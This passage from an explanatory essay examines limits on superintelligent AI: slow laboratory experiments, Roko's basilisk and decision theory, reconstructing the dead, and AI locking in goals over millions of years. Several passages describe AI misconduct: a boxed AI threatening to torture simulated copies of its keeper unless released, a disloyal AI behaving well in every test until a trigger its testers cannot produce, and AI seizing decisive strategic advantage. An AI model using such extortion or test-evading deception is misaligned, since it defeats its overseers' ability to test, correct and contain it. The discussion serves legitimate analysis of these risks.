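Designing new proteins still takes testing. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins to stick to particular targets. For one viral protein, 88% of its designs worked, but none worked for a human protein involved in inflammation. A laboratory that once had to screen thousands of candidates may now need only a few dozen, but it can't tell which ones work without testing them.

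### AI-run laboratories

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues that AI cannot gather the data it needs by itself. He points out that language models improved so fast because they absorbed knowledge that billions of people had built up over millennia. Now that they have absorbed most of it, he expects more training on the same material to bring diminishing returns. Getting new knowledge means acting in the world, guided by experience and a sense of what matters. He thinks groups of people with instruments and AI tools do this best, and that no AI could do it alone, whatever its computing power.

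Heylighen is right that thinking can't replace contact with the world, but that doesn't mean people must provide the contact. Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments and directs robots or human assistants, much as a senior scientist directs students.

A small version of this already exists. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to make proteins more cheaply outside living cells. The model used the results of each round to design the next. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier method.

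If each reaction took four hours, running all 36,000 one by one would have taken more than 16 years. By running thousands at once, the laboratory had to wait only six times. The problem suited this approach because the ingredients were known, the reactions were short and a machine could measure success directly. The researchers tested only one protein, and people still had to prepare the chemicals and improve the procedures. The result shows that AI can do more than analyse data that people give it, but we can infer little from it about research in which each result takes a year.

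Running experiments faster can also produce mistakes faster. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the measurements concluded that none was new, because the software had misread patterns from known or disordered compounds. A system that builds on its own results without outside checks could repeat such a mistake in thousands of later experiments.

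### Why mathematics is different

AI's greatest successes in 2026 have been in mathematics, where it needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs a computer can check. They also mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. People who expect a superintelligence to invent at will can reasonably ask why physics or medicine should be harder.

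One reason is that a failed attempt can take far less time and money in mathematics than in drug development. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof in seconds or minutes, at almost no expense, so an AI can make millions of attempts and keep the one that works. Its developers can also train it on the results. A drug trial can take years, cost a great deal of money and still give an ambiguous answer.

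A mathematician also starts with the rules. Theorems about whole numbers follow from the axioms, so enough thought can in principle find any proof that exists. A chemist has no axioms from which to deduce whether a new molecule will damage the liver. The laws of physics may determine the answer, but deriving it from them would require simulating the liver and the rest of a body whose exact state nobody knows.

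Heylighen calls mathematics a closed world and cites early evidence that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended research questions. That evidence may be out of date, since Anthropic's agents came close to solving an open problem in AI safety. But that research also took place on computers, where experiments are fast.

Part of the success does carry over, since an AI that is good at proofs can also find errors in software, design faster algorithms and work out what a physical theory predicts. Luuk accepts that a superintelligence could advance very rapidly in purely digital fields, such as hacking, where trial and error can be quick enough. He also discusses the possibility that people already know enough to build something catastrophic, so that an AI would only have to combine existing knowledge. If so, the slowness of experiments would offer little protection, and access to equipment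 and materials would matter more.

Mathematicians can also develop the tools for a theory long before physicists need them. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it to describe gravity. But most physicists accepted Einstein's theory only after astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. A superintelligence might have designed the detector much sooner, but somebody would still have had to build the 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the Franco-Swiss border and collide protons in it.

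## Acting on the past

Even a system that could invent anything could do nothing before it was built. The most extreme claim about godlike AI is that it could still affect people who lived earlier, by influencing their choices or by recreating them to punish them. This claim assumes that people can work out in advance what a future AI would do, and that the AI would act in a certain way because people had foreseen it.

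People respond to expected events all the time, as when they buy flood insurance. The dispute is over whether an AI could have a reason to act for the sake of reactions that have already happened.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of the claim comes from a post by a user called Roko on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would do so much good that it would want people to have built it as early and as surely as possible. It might therefore punish anyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare money to reducing them, because people who foresaw this policy would give more. Those who had never heard of the idea couldn't respond to it, so the AI would have no reason to threaten them. If Roko was right, reading the post put the reader in danger, so the thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk,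 after a legendary creature that kills with a glance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. Many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users believed the argument. In 2014, *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Rob Bensinger disputed this account in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. Other users had promptly rejected the argument, and Roko had meant it as a reason not to build such an AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

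Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that somebody might repair the argument and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero. The ban had made the idea famous, and the article also quotes him as calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

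The evidence about readers' distress is thin and doesn't show how many people were affected, but some clearly were. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had had terrible nightmares, a commenter on Bensinger's post recalled someone who was "hideously upset", and RationalWiki reports serious distress among some readers. The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* also describes anxiety on the forum and discusses how the idea draws on older religious arguments. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the LessWrong moderator Raemon describes readers caught in an anxiety loop that no explanation ends, because they always wonder whether they have missed something. Raemon suggests thinking about something else or going outside, but doesn't know what works best.

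### Five premises

The threat is real only if all of these are true:

- A superintelligence will exist.
- It will know who had heard of it and did not help.
- It will be able to recreate those who have died.
- Harming a recreated person will count as harming the original.
- Punishing these people will serve the AI's goals.

If each of the five premises had a 10% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were would be one in 100,000. The premises about recreating people matter only for those who die before the AI arrives. Some forecasters expect superintelligence within ten years, when most of today's readers could still be alive. For those readers, the argument depends mainly on whether punishment would serve the AI's goals, which is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

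### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle about choices that someone else has predicted, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the player to take only that box. Otherwise she has left it empty.

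There is a good argument for each choice:

- **Take only box B.** Players who do this get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who take both get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.
- **Take both boxes.** The money is already in box B or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. Either way, taking both brings $1,000 more.

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, so they recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only box B, because they judge an act by how good an outcome it would be evidence for. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured both boxes and 31% favoured one.

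The puzzle arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Players who take only box B do better on average whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if she does no better than a coin toss, her prediction is unrelated to the choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent using this theory treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure, like a calculator's answer to a sum, and asks which output would have the best results wherever something computes that procedure. The theory is a successor to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed by 2010 and Roko used.

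Suppose a woman and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each. If both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons identically, so both end up with $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory sees that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates. Her twin does too, and they get $1,000,000 each.

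Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the Earth. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will too, though no signal passes between them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the player is like the second calculator. People call this acausal influence, meaning that one agent's choice is supposed to affect another's through prediction alone. The player's choice matches the earlier prediction because both come from the same reasoning, not because the choice changes the past.

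A correlation is not always enough for such influence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an extortion attempt in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because once she has the letter, payment would prove that the house has no termites. But paying does not change whether the termites are there. If 1% of such rumours are true, homeowners who would pay lose an average of $10,990, while those who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

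#### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he found the theory unconvincing when he reviewed the paper for a journal. To compare options, the agent must suppose that a mathematical procedure gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for working out what would be different. They acknowledge that this is an open problem.

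Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. He values existing, and he would probably not exist if the theory recommended against having children. The theory therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable, even though his father has already made his decision. Schwarz takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

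Functional decision theory has some standing in academic philosophy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends it. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that academic decision theorists mostly don't take it very seriously, while many people in the community around LessWrong do. Roko's argument needs the theory to be true, so it starts from a disputed premise.

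### When a policy of punishment would pay

In Roko's scenario, a person living today acts as Newcomb's predictor and the future AI as the player. The person guesses whether the AI will punish people and decides whether to help. Years later, the AI decides whether to punish.

By the time the AI exists, people have either helped bring it about or not. Punishing someone would use resources and could not make the AI arrive sooner, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to do it. It might still punish people to deter others from opposing it in future, as human rulers do, but this ordinary deterrence would not influence the past. An AI whose builders had given it a desire for revenge might also punish people, but it would do so whether or not anyone had foreseen it.

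An AI that followed functional decision theory would compare policies. A policy of punishing people who didn't help would pay only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₁ is the chance that people help if the AI is going to punish those who don't, p₀ is the chance that they help if it isn't, V is the value of the help to the AI, and C is the value the AI expects to lose by carrying out the punishments. The difference p₁ − p₀ measures only the help that depends on whether the AI will actually punish people. Suppose 5% of people would help out of fear whether or not the AI was going to punish anyone. Then p₁ and p₀ are equal, and punishing brings the AI no extra help, so it does better to let people worry and never punish them.

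The difference depends on how well people can predict the AI. Suppose someone guesses its policy correctly with probability a, and has a chance h of helping if they expect punishment and no chance otherwise. Then

p₁ − p₀ = h × a − h × (1 − a) = h × (2a − 1)

If the guess is no better than a coin toss, a is 0.5 and the difference is zero.

A defender of Roko's argument could reply that a very small edge would be enough. If a is 0.51 and h is 0.1, the difference is 0.002. Punishment might take so little of a superintelligence's resources that V is a million times C, and the policy's expected gain would then be 2,000 times C. The arithmetic is fair, and nobody can prove that the difference is exactly zero. But people today don't have the AI's code or know who will design it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even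 on purpose. The difference could also be negative, because people who expect an AI to torture them have a reason to stop anyone from building it, like Roko's mob.

The table sets out the possibilities.

| How the AI reasons | The person who foresees it | What the AI gains by punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Anyone | Nothing, because the help has come or it hasn't |
| Functionally | Cannot predict the AI's choice | Nothing, because the help doesn't depend on the policy |
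| Functionally | Can predict it but refuses to give in | Nothing, and it bears the cost |
| Functionally | Can predict it and gives in | Possibly something, if the help is worth the cost |

### Refusing threats

Someone who would never give in has an h of zero, so threatening them is never worthwhile. Yudkowsky made this argument in his first angry comment, where he recommended accepting all acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all blackmail. Both depend on prediction, but a trading partner offers something the other side wants, while a blackmailer's target would be better off if the blackmailer had never thought of them.

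Schwarz argues against refusal using the example of a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and who will never face blackmail again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who are known to refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the man is already facing a blackmailer and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". This is a strong objection to the theory, but it doesn't support the basilisk argument. The man would be paying to silence a blackmailer who exists, whereas the basilisk has made no threat to anyone. Someone who adopts Schwarz's causal reasoning should also expect an AI that reasons causally to leave people alone once it exists.

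A better objection is that some people do give in, so a threat aimed at everyone might still benefit the AI. But an AI that could predict people well enough to make such threats could also tell who would refuse, and would gain nothing by threatening them. If it couldn't tell people apart, it would have to punish many who refused for each one who gave in, which would make the threat less worthwhile.

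Refusing a demand some of the time can be enough to discourage it. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. Demanding $6 then earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for an equal share. Nobody has yet turned such rules into a general theory that provably resists every kind of blackmail.

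### Other possible AIs and Pascal's wager

The basilisk is only one of many AIs that someone could imagine. Another might punish everyone who had helped the basilisk, and a third might punish people for giving in to threats. Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a group called the Zizians, wrote that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world. Nobody could obey both that coalition and the basilisk, which would punish people for doing too little to save the world.

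The best reply to this objection is that the imagined AIs are not all equally likely. Almost any AI with goals would want to exist so that it could pursue them, while few would have a reason to punish people for helping some other AI. Threats in favour of building AI might therefore outnumber threats against it. But each AI would want people to build it in particular, and money for one project may help that project overtake the others. The AIs might agree among themselves to reward help for any of them, but nobody today could work out the terms, so someone who wanted to obey still wouldn't know which project to fund.

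The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal similarly argued that believing in God is prudent. Believers give up little, and if God exists the reward is infinite. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so the wager seems worthwhile however unlikely God is. The usual objection is that the same calculation supports every other god who might offer infinite rewards, including one who rewards only atheists.

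Unlike Pascal's God, the basilisk could inflict only finite punishments, because an AI in this universe would have limited energy. A low enough probability can therefore make the expected harm small. If the punishment were a billion times as bad as the burden of helping, but had a one in a trillion chance, the expected harm would be only a thousandth of that burden. This makes the basilisk less compelling than Pascal's wager, although someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand would still have reason to worry. A more reassuring difference is that the basilisk has a motive only if people give in, whereas God's existence doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts the wager. Dismissing the basilisk therefore removes the reason for its threat.

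### Bringing back the dead

To punish people who had died, an AI would first have to recreate them, which would require something close to the information that was in their brains. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If storing the strength of each connection takes about five bits, the total is about 60 terabytes, not including the record of which cells are connected. The table compares this with the traces an 80-year life might leave, using the same figures for speech and sound as the earlier calculation about recording everyone.

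| Record | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes of emails and messages | 0.0001 terabytes |
| The person's genome | 0.00075 terabytes |
| Transcripts of everything the person said | 0.0028 terabytes |
| A continuous sound recording | 5 terabytes |
| Strengths of the connections in the brain | 60 terabytes |

Hardly anyone leaves a sound recording of their whole life, and most of such a recording would be traffic, television and other people. If someone left 100 megabytes of messages, that would be less than two millionths of the data needed to store the connections in their brain. An enormous number of different brains could have written those messages, and the AI could not work out which one did by thinking harder.

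These figures exaggerate the difficulty of making a good likeness. Brains have much in common, and much of their fine detail may not affect personality. An AI that knew a lot about people could fill in many gaps with good guesses, as did the language model that imitated people's survey answers after a two-hour interview. But a likeness that answers as the dead person would have may still lack most of their memories, and nobody could check its version of private memories that left no trace.

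#### Lost information and escaped light

Most physicists think the basic laws of physics never destroy information. When a letter burns, its contents survive in principle in the exact motions of the smoke, ash, heat and light. To read it again, someone would have to measure all of these with extraordinary precision and calculate backwards. This fails for the same reason long forecasts do, because chaos makes tiny errors grow in either direction. A brain that decays or burns is lost in the same way, though a well-preserved brain might still contain much of its structure.

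Some of the information has also left the Earth. Light that escaped into space in 1926 is now 100 light years away. An AI built in 2030 could never catch up with it, however powerful it became, because nothing can travel faster than light. A telescope already in its path could have recorded the light and sent the recording back, but someone else would have had to build that telescope, and the AI would have to find it.

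Light from past events can also reach the Earth late by reflecting off dust. In 2008 astronomers studied such light from a star that people had seen explode in 1572. But an exploding star is vastly brighter than a human body. At a distance of ten light years, even with nothing in the way, the heat radiation from a human body would deliver about one photon (the smallest unit of light) to each square metre every 50,000 years, which is too little to reconstruct a person's life with any arrangement of mirrors.

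An AI could try to avoid the problem by creating minds at random until it made the right one. *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation* considers this idea and assumes that a mind takes about 10^15 bits to describe. The chance that a random mind would match a given person is then 1 in 2^(10^15), a number with about 300 trillion digits. The AI also couldn't recognise a match, because it would have nothing to compare it with.

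### Would the copy be the same person?

Even a perfect copy might not be the person who died. People who think identity consists in a pattern of memories and character would say it is the same person. Those who think identity depends on an unbroken physical or mental history would say the copy is a new person with someone else's memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the question may have no deep answer, and that what matters is how strongly later mental states are connected to earlier ones.

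Readers of Scott Alexander's blog argued over this in the comments on *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Carson McNeil, a doctoral student in neuroscience, argued that if a mind is information, caring about a copy is about as justified as caring about oneself next year. Another reader objected that he would one day become his future self but would never experience the copy's life. McNeil answered a similar objection about continuity by pointing out that experience also stops under anaesthesia, and people don't usually think they die then.

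No experiment could settle whether a copy is the same person, because a good copy would sincerely claim to be the original. The answer affects whether someone has a selfish reason to fear the basilisk, but the punishment would be wrong either way, because torturing a new person is no better than torturing the original.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, imagined an AI locked in a box that tells its keeper it has already created a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message, and will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If this is true, the chance that he is the original is one in 1,000,001, so he would almost certainly be one of the copies under threat. The keeper has good reason to doubt it, because the AI would have had to scan his brain in great detail. A future AI using the same trick on someone long dead would first have to recover the lost details of that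 person's brain.

### Scott Alexander's superentity

*The Hour I First Believed* also contains the most ambitious picture of acausal influence. Alexander published it on April Fools' Day, and the post is at least half a joke, but the argument is careful enough to attract serious criticism. It concludes that an all-knowing being identical with the moral law watches over every possible world. In outline, the steps are:

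1. Every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed.
2. Many universes produce a superintelligence that takes complete control of its own universe. These AIs can't send each other signals, but each can calculate what the others are like.
3. They trade by prediction. An AI that wants paperclips spares a young civilization in its universe, because an AI elsewhere that cares about living things will make paperclips out of an empty star in return.
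4. Separate trades are inefficient, so the AIs merge their goals instead. Alexander calls this a values handshake. If one AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war against another, both adopt a 60–40 mixture of their goals.
5. Strong AIs also give weight to the goals of weak ones, because they might have been weak themselves.
6. All the AIs end up trying to satisfy everyone's goals as far as possible, which utilitarians regard as the moral law.

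The fifth step comes from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin and asks for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, God pays $1,000,000, but only to people who would have handed over the $5 after heads. Someone who hears the rules before the toss should want to be someone who pays, since this is worth an average of $499,997.50. After heads, though, paying looks like losing $5 for nothing. Alexander argues that, by the same reasoning, a strong AI should help AIs that had worse luck.

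Humans could take part in a small way. The superentity has no direct power in a universe without a member of the pact, but it could simulate people there and continue their lives in the simulation after they died. People who foresaw this might behave well in the hope of a reward. Alexander compares this to Roko's basilisk, except that the superentity only asks people to be good.

#### Heinen's critique

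Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that trade between universes fails whether the simulations are perfect or not. Heinen writes that a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so the AI could not learn anything from its own simulation. This half of the argument is weak because an AI could look at a simulation on its own computer without receiving anything from the other universe, just as a person can read an exact copy of a letter without communicating with whoever holds the original.

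Heinen's argument about imperfect simulations is much stronger. Any small error would grow until the simulated universe no longer matched the real one, and the AI couldn't detect the mismatch because it can't observe the original. A simple AI also couldn't keep up with a simulation of a more complex one. The AIs would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only through the kind of trade that already depends on it. Heinen also doubts that everything is mathematical, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to include it.

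If two AIs simulate each other, each simulation must contain the other's simulation, and so on without end. *Acausal normalcy* proposes that they avoid this nesting by using proofs instead. Suppose each AI cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof of the statement that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Both AIs can therefore find the proof and cooperate. Each AI still has to know how the other works, however, and AIs in separate universes can't exchange their code as two in the same laboratory might.

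Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if many beings elsewhere reason as we do, taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. This doesn't require anyone to simulate a particular partner, but everyone still has to estimate what distant beings value and how closely their decisions match ours.

Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* finds it plausible that many superintelligences will follow some common law, but expects the law to look alien. If most civilizations fail to give their AIs the goals they intended, the pact would average the mistaken goals. Some AIs might never join, because those that start with causal decision theory may have no reason to adopt a theory that permits such trades. And if the pact counts every being equally, it would give the most weight to the beings that multiply fastest, and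 few people would call such a pact the moral law.

Trade also works only if the two sides are close enough in power for the weaker one to have something worthwhile to offer, as *Acausal Trade* notes. An AI that ruled a universe would have little use for one person's good behaviour in another universe, and the person would have no way to find out what it wanted.

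## Holding power over the far future

Influencing the future requires only ordinary cause and effect, not the disputed decision theory behind Roko's basilisk. The US Constitution, written in 1787, still shapes American elections, but its framers could not stop later generations from amending it or arguing over what it means. Some people expect that an AI could keep one set of goals in force for millions of years, which no human founder has managed.

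### Singletons and decisive advantages

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a single power at the top of the world. It could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and would have effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. The definition doesn't specify who is in charge, so a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

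A singleton might arise from what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whoever has such a lead may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though its few bombs may not have been enough. Bostrom expects an AI to have fewer reasons to hold back, since a government has to worry whether its own soldiers and officials will go along.

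A singleton could still change its goals, whereas lock-in requires that they last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in if it was uncertain before a certain time and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction would count. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* instead requires that the feature be almost impossible to change. If founders built an institution that could easily change its goals but would never want to, those goals would be locked in under the first definition but not under Ord's. *What is lock-in* gives a narrower definition by Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

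### Why regimes have ended

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI would make it feasible to run an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume only that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

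Their case begins with the reasons states have failed to last.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How AI might remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and stored copies can replace them |
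| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant institution could be too far ahead for an invention to help its opponents much |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or allow it to succeed | AI systems that share the institution's goals could replace the soldiers |

Removing one cause of rulers losing power may not extend their rule by much if the other causes remain. Finnveden and colleagues mention Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

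### Copies and majority votes

An institution that stores its goals digitally can protect them against random damage. Suppose every stored bit has a chance p of flipping each year. The institution keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, so the result is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the pair, and all three are wrong with probability p³. The total is

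3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, the vote goes wrong about three times in a million. The error rate falls very quickly as more copies are added.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong about a bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 25 | 5 in 10^33 |

The institution must also repair the copies after each vote. If nobody did so for 1,000 years, about 43% of the bits in each copy would be wrong, and about 40% would still be wrong after a vote. Even with yearly repairs, three copies would be nearly worthless after a million years. But with yearly repairs and 25 copies of 60 terabytes, the rough figure used earlier for the strengths of the connections in a human brain, the chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion years would be under three in a million.

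This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread them across the Earth and later across space. Deliberate tampering is harder to guard against. If a computer virus had a one in 10,000 chance each year of altering all the copies in the same way, adding more copies could not bring the yearly error rate below that.

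### Keeping the meaning

Preserving what a goal means is much harder than preserving its wording. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. People still have the text, but its writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technology creates.

Their solution is to store minds as well as texts. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders, and the institution would then save a copy of the AI. Whenever a new question arose, the institution could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The fresh copy would have had no time to drift from the founders' views.

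Error correction works on data because there are original bits to recover, but a ruling on a case that the founders never imagined has no original to compare it with. Whoever explains the case also has to choose what to include, and a different summary might lead to a different ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving many copies the arguments in different orders and letting them discuss the answer. This would remove some accidental errors, but not a blind spot that all the copies share.

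The AI systems that carry out the rulings have to keep learning about the world, and this might change their goals. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and test them in simulated crises. A disloyal system might still behave well in every test if it waited for a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Tools for reading an AI's internal workings might reveal such a system, if they become good enough.

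As a last resort, an institution could ban whatever might change its goals, including new philosophy and new technology. Without new technology, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. If careful reflection leads everyone to similar values, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in different values.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that the institution could store information and defend itself than that it could keep AI loyal to the intended goals. They point out that a dominant institution would find this problem easier than today's companies do, because it could use slow and expensive methods without losing to a competitor. If nobody solves the problem, they think AI systems with unintended goals are more likely than people to end up in charge.

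### Rivals, disasters and distance

The argument assumes an institution that already dominates the world. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and arm it. They see agreement as a much greater obstacle than cost, though rival powers might find it easier to compromise if they could jointly build an AI to enforce the deal.

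Once dominant, the institution could have loyal AI systems that outnumbered people and other AIs, and could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space. The main doubt raised in the paper is about hacking, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might bring down a highly centralised one.

Copies of a human mind could also soon end up fighting one another, because each would want its own happiness. For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed AI, which need not have selfish goals. But nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably lacks them.

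Natural disasters matter more over such long periods than they do in ordinary politics. Ord puts the risk that one will destroy human civilization at about one in 10,000 per century. At that constant rate, civilization would have only a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. AI systems would be more likely to survive, because an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption threatens people everywhere mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need with dust, while machines could run on nuclear power.

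Disasters are only one way an institution could fail. To have an even chance of lasting a million years at a constant level of risk, it would have to keep its total yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come anywhere near this. However, the risk could fall over time, and the authors expect a stable institution to keep investing in stability. If it had a 1% risk of failing in its first century and the risk halved every century, its chance of ever failing would be under 2%.

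Distance rules out central control of a large region of space. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a reply to a message sent across it would take at least 200,000 years to arrive. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, or send out colonies with the same goals and the same rules for settling later disagreements.

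Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that competition would shape such colonies, because those that put the most into expanding would reach new territory first. Competition can only have this effect if the colonies differ, and exact copying would leave little difference between them. So the objection depends largely on whether the meaning of the goals drifts. Distance could also make division permanent. If independent groups left in different directions and could never coordinate again, this would also be lock-in in the paper's sense, although nobody would rule the whole.

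The remaining threats are alien civilizations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and any physical event that destroys the whole universe. People would probably not encounter aliens for billions of years, according to the models Finnveden and colleagues consider best. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. This is a judgement that no evidence could test on that scale.

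In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in a weak point in his case that events this century might affect the next billions of years. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail about storage and defence, but far less about how anyone would come to dominate the world.

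### How far ahead AI can work now

The best-known evidence comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The group times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

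In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

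If a working week is 40 hours and a century of full-time work is 200,000 hours, the gap is about 12 doublings. At the reported pace, AI would complete century-long tasks by the summer of 2030. But even if the trend continued, it wouldn't show that an AI could govern for a century. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent may finish it far faster than a person. Nobody would have seen whether the agent's goals stayed the same over a hundred years, or whether its policies worked.

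The tasks are also unlike governing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program can score them, that they involve no other agents, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A ruler has opponents, makes some mistakes that can't be undone, and may not learn for decades whether a decision was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own use, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models did much better than those of a year earlier, though, and Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar".

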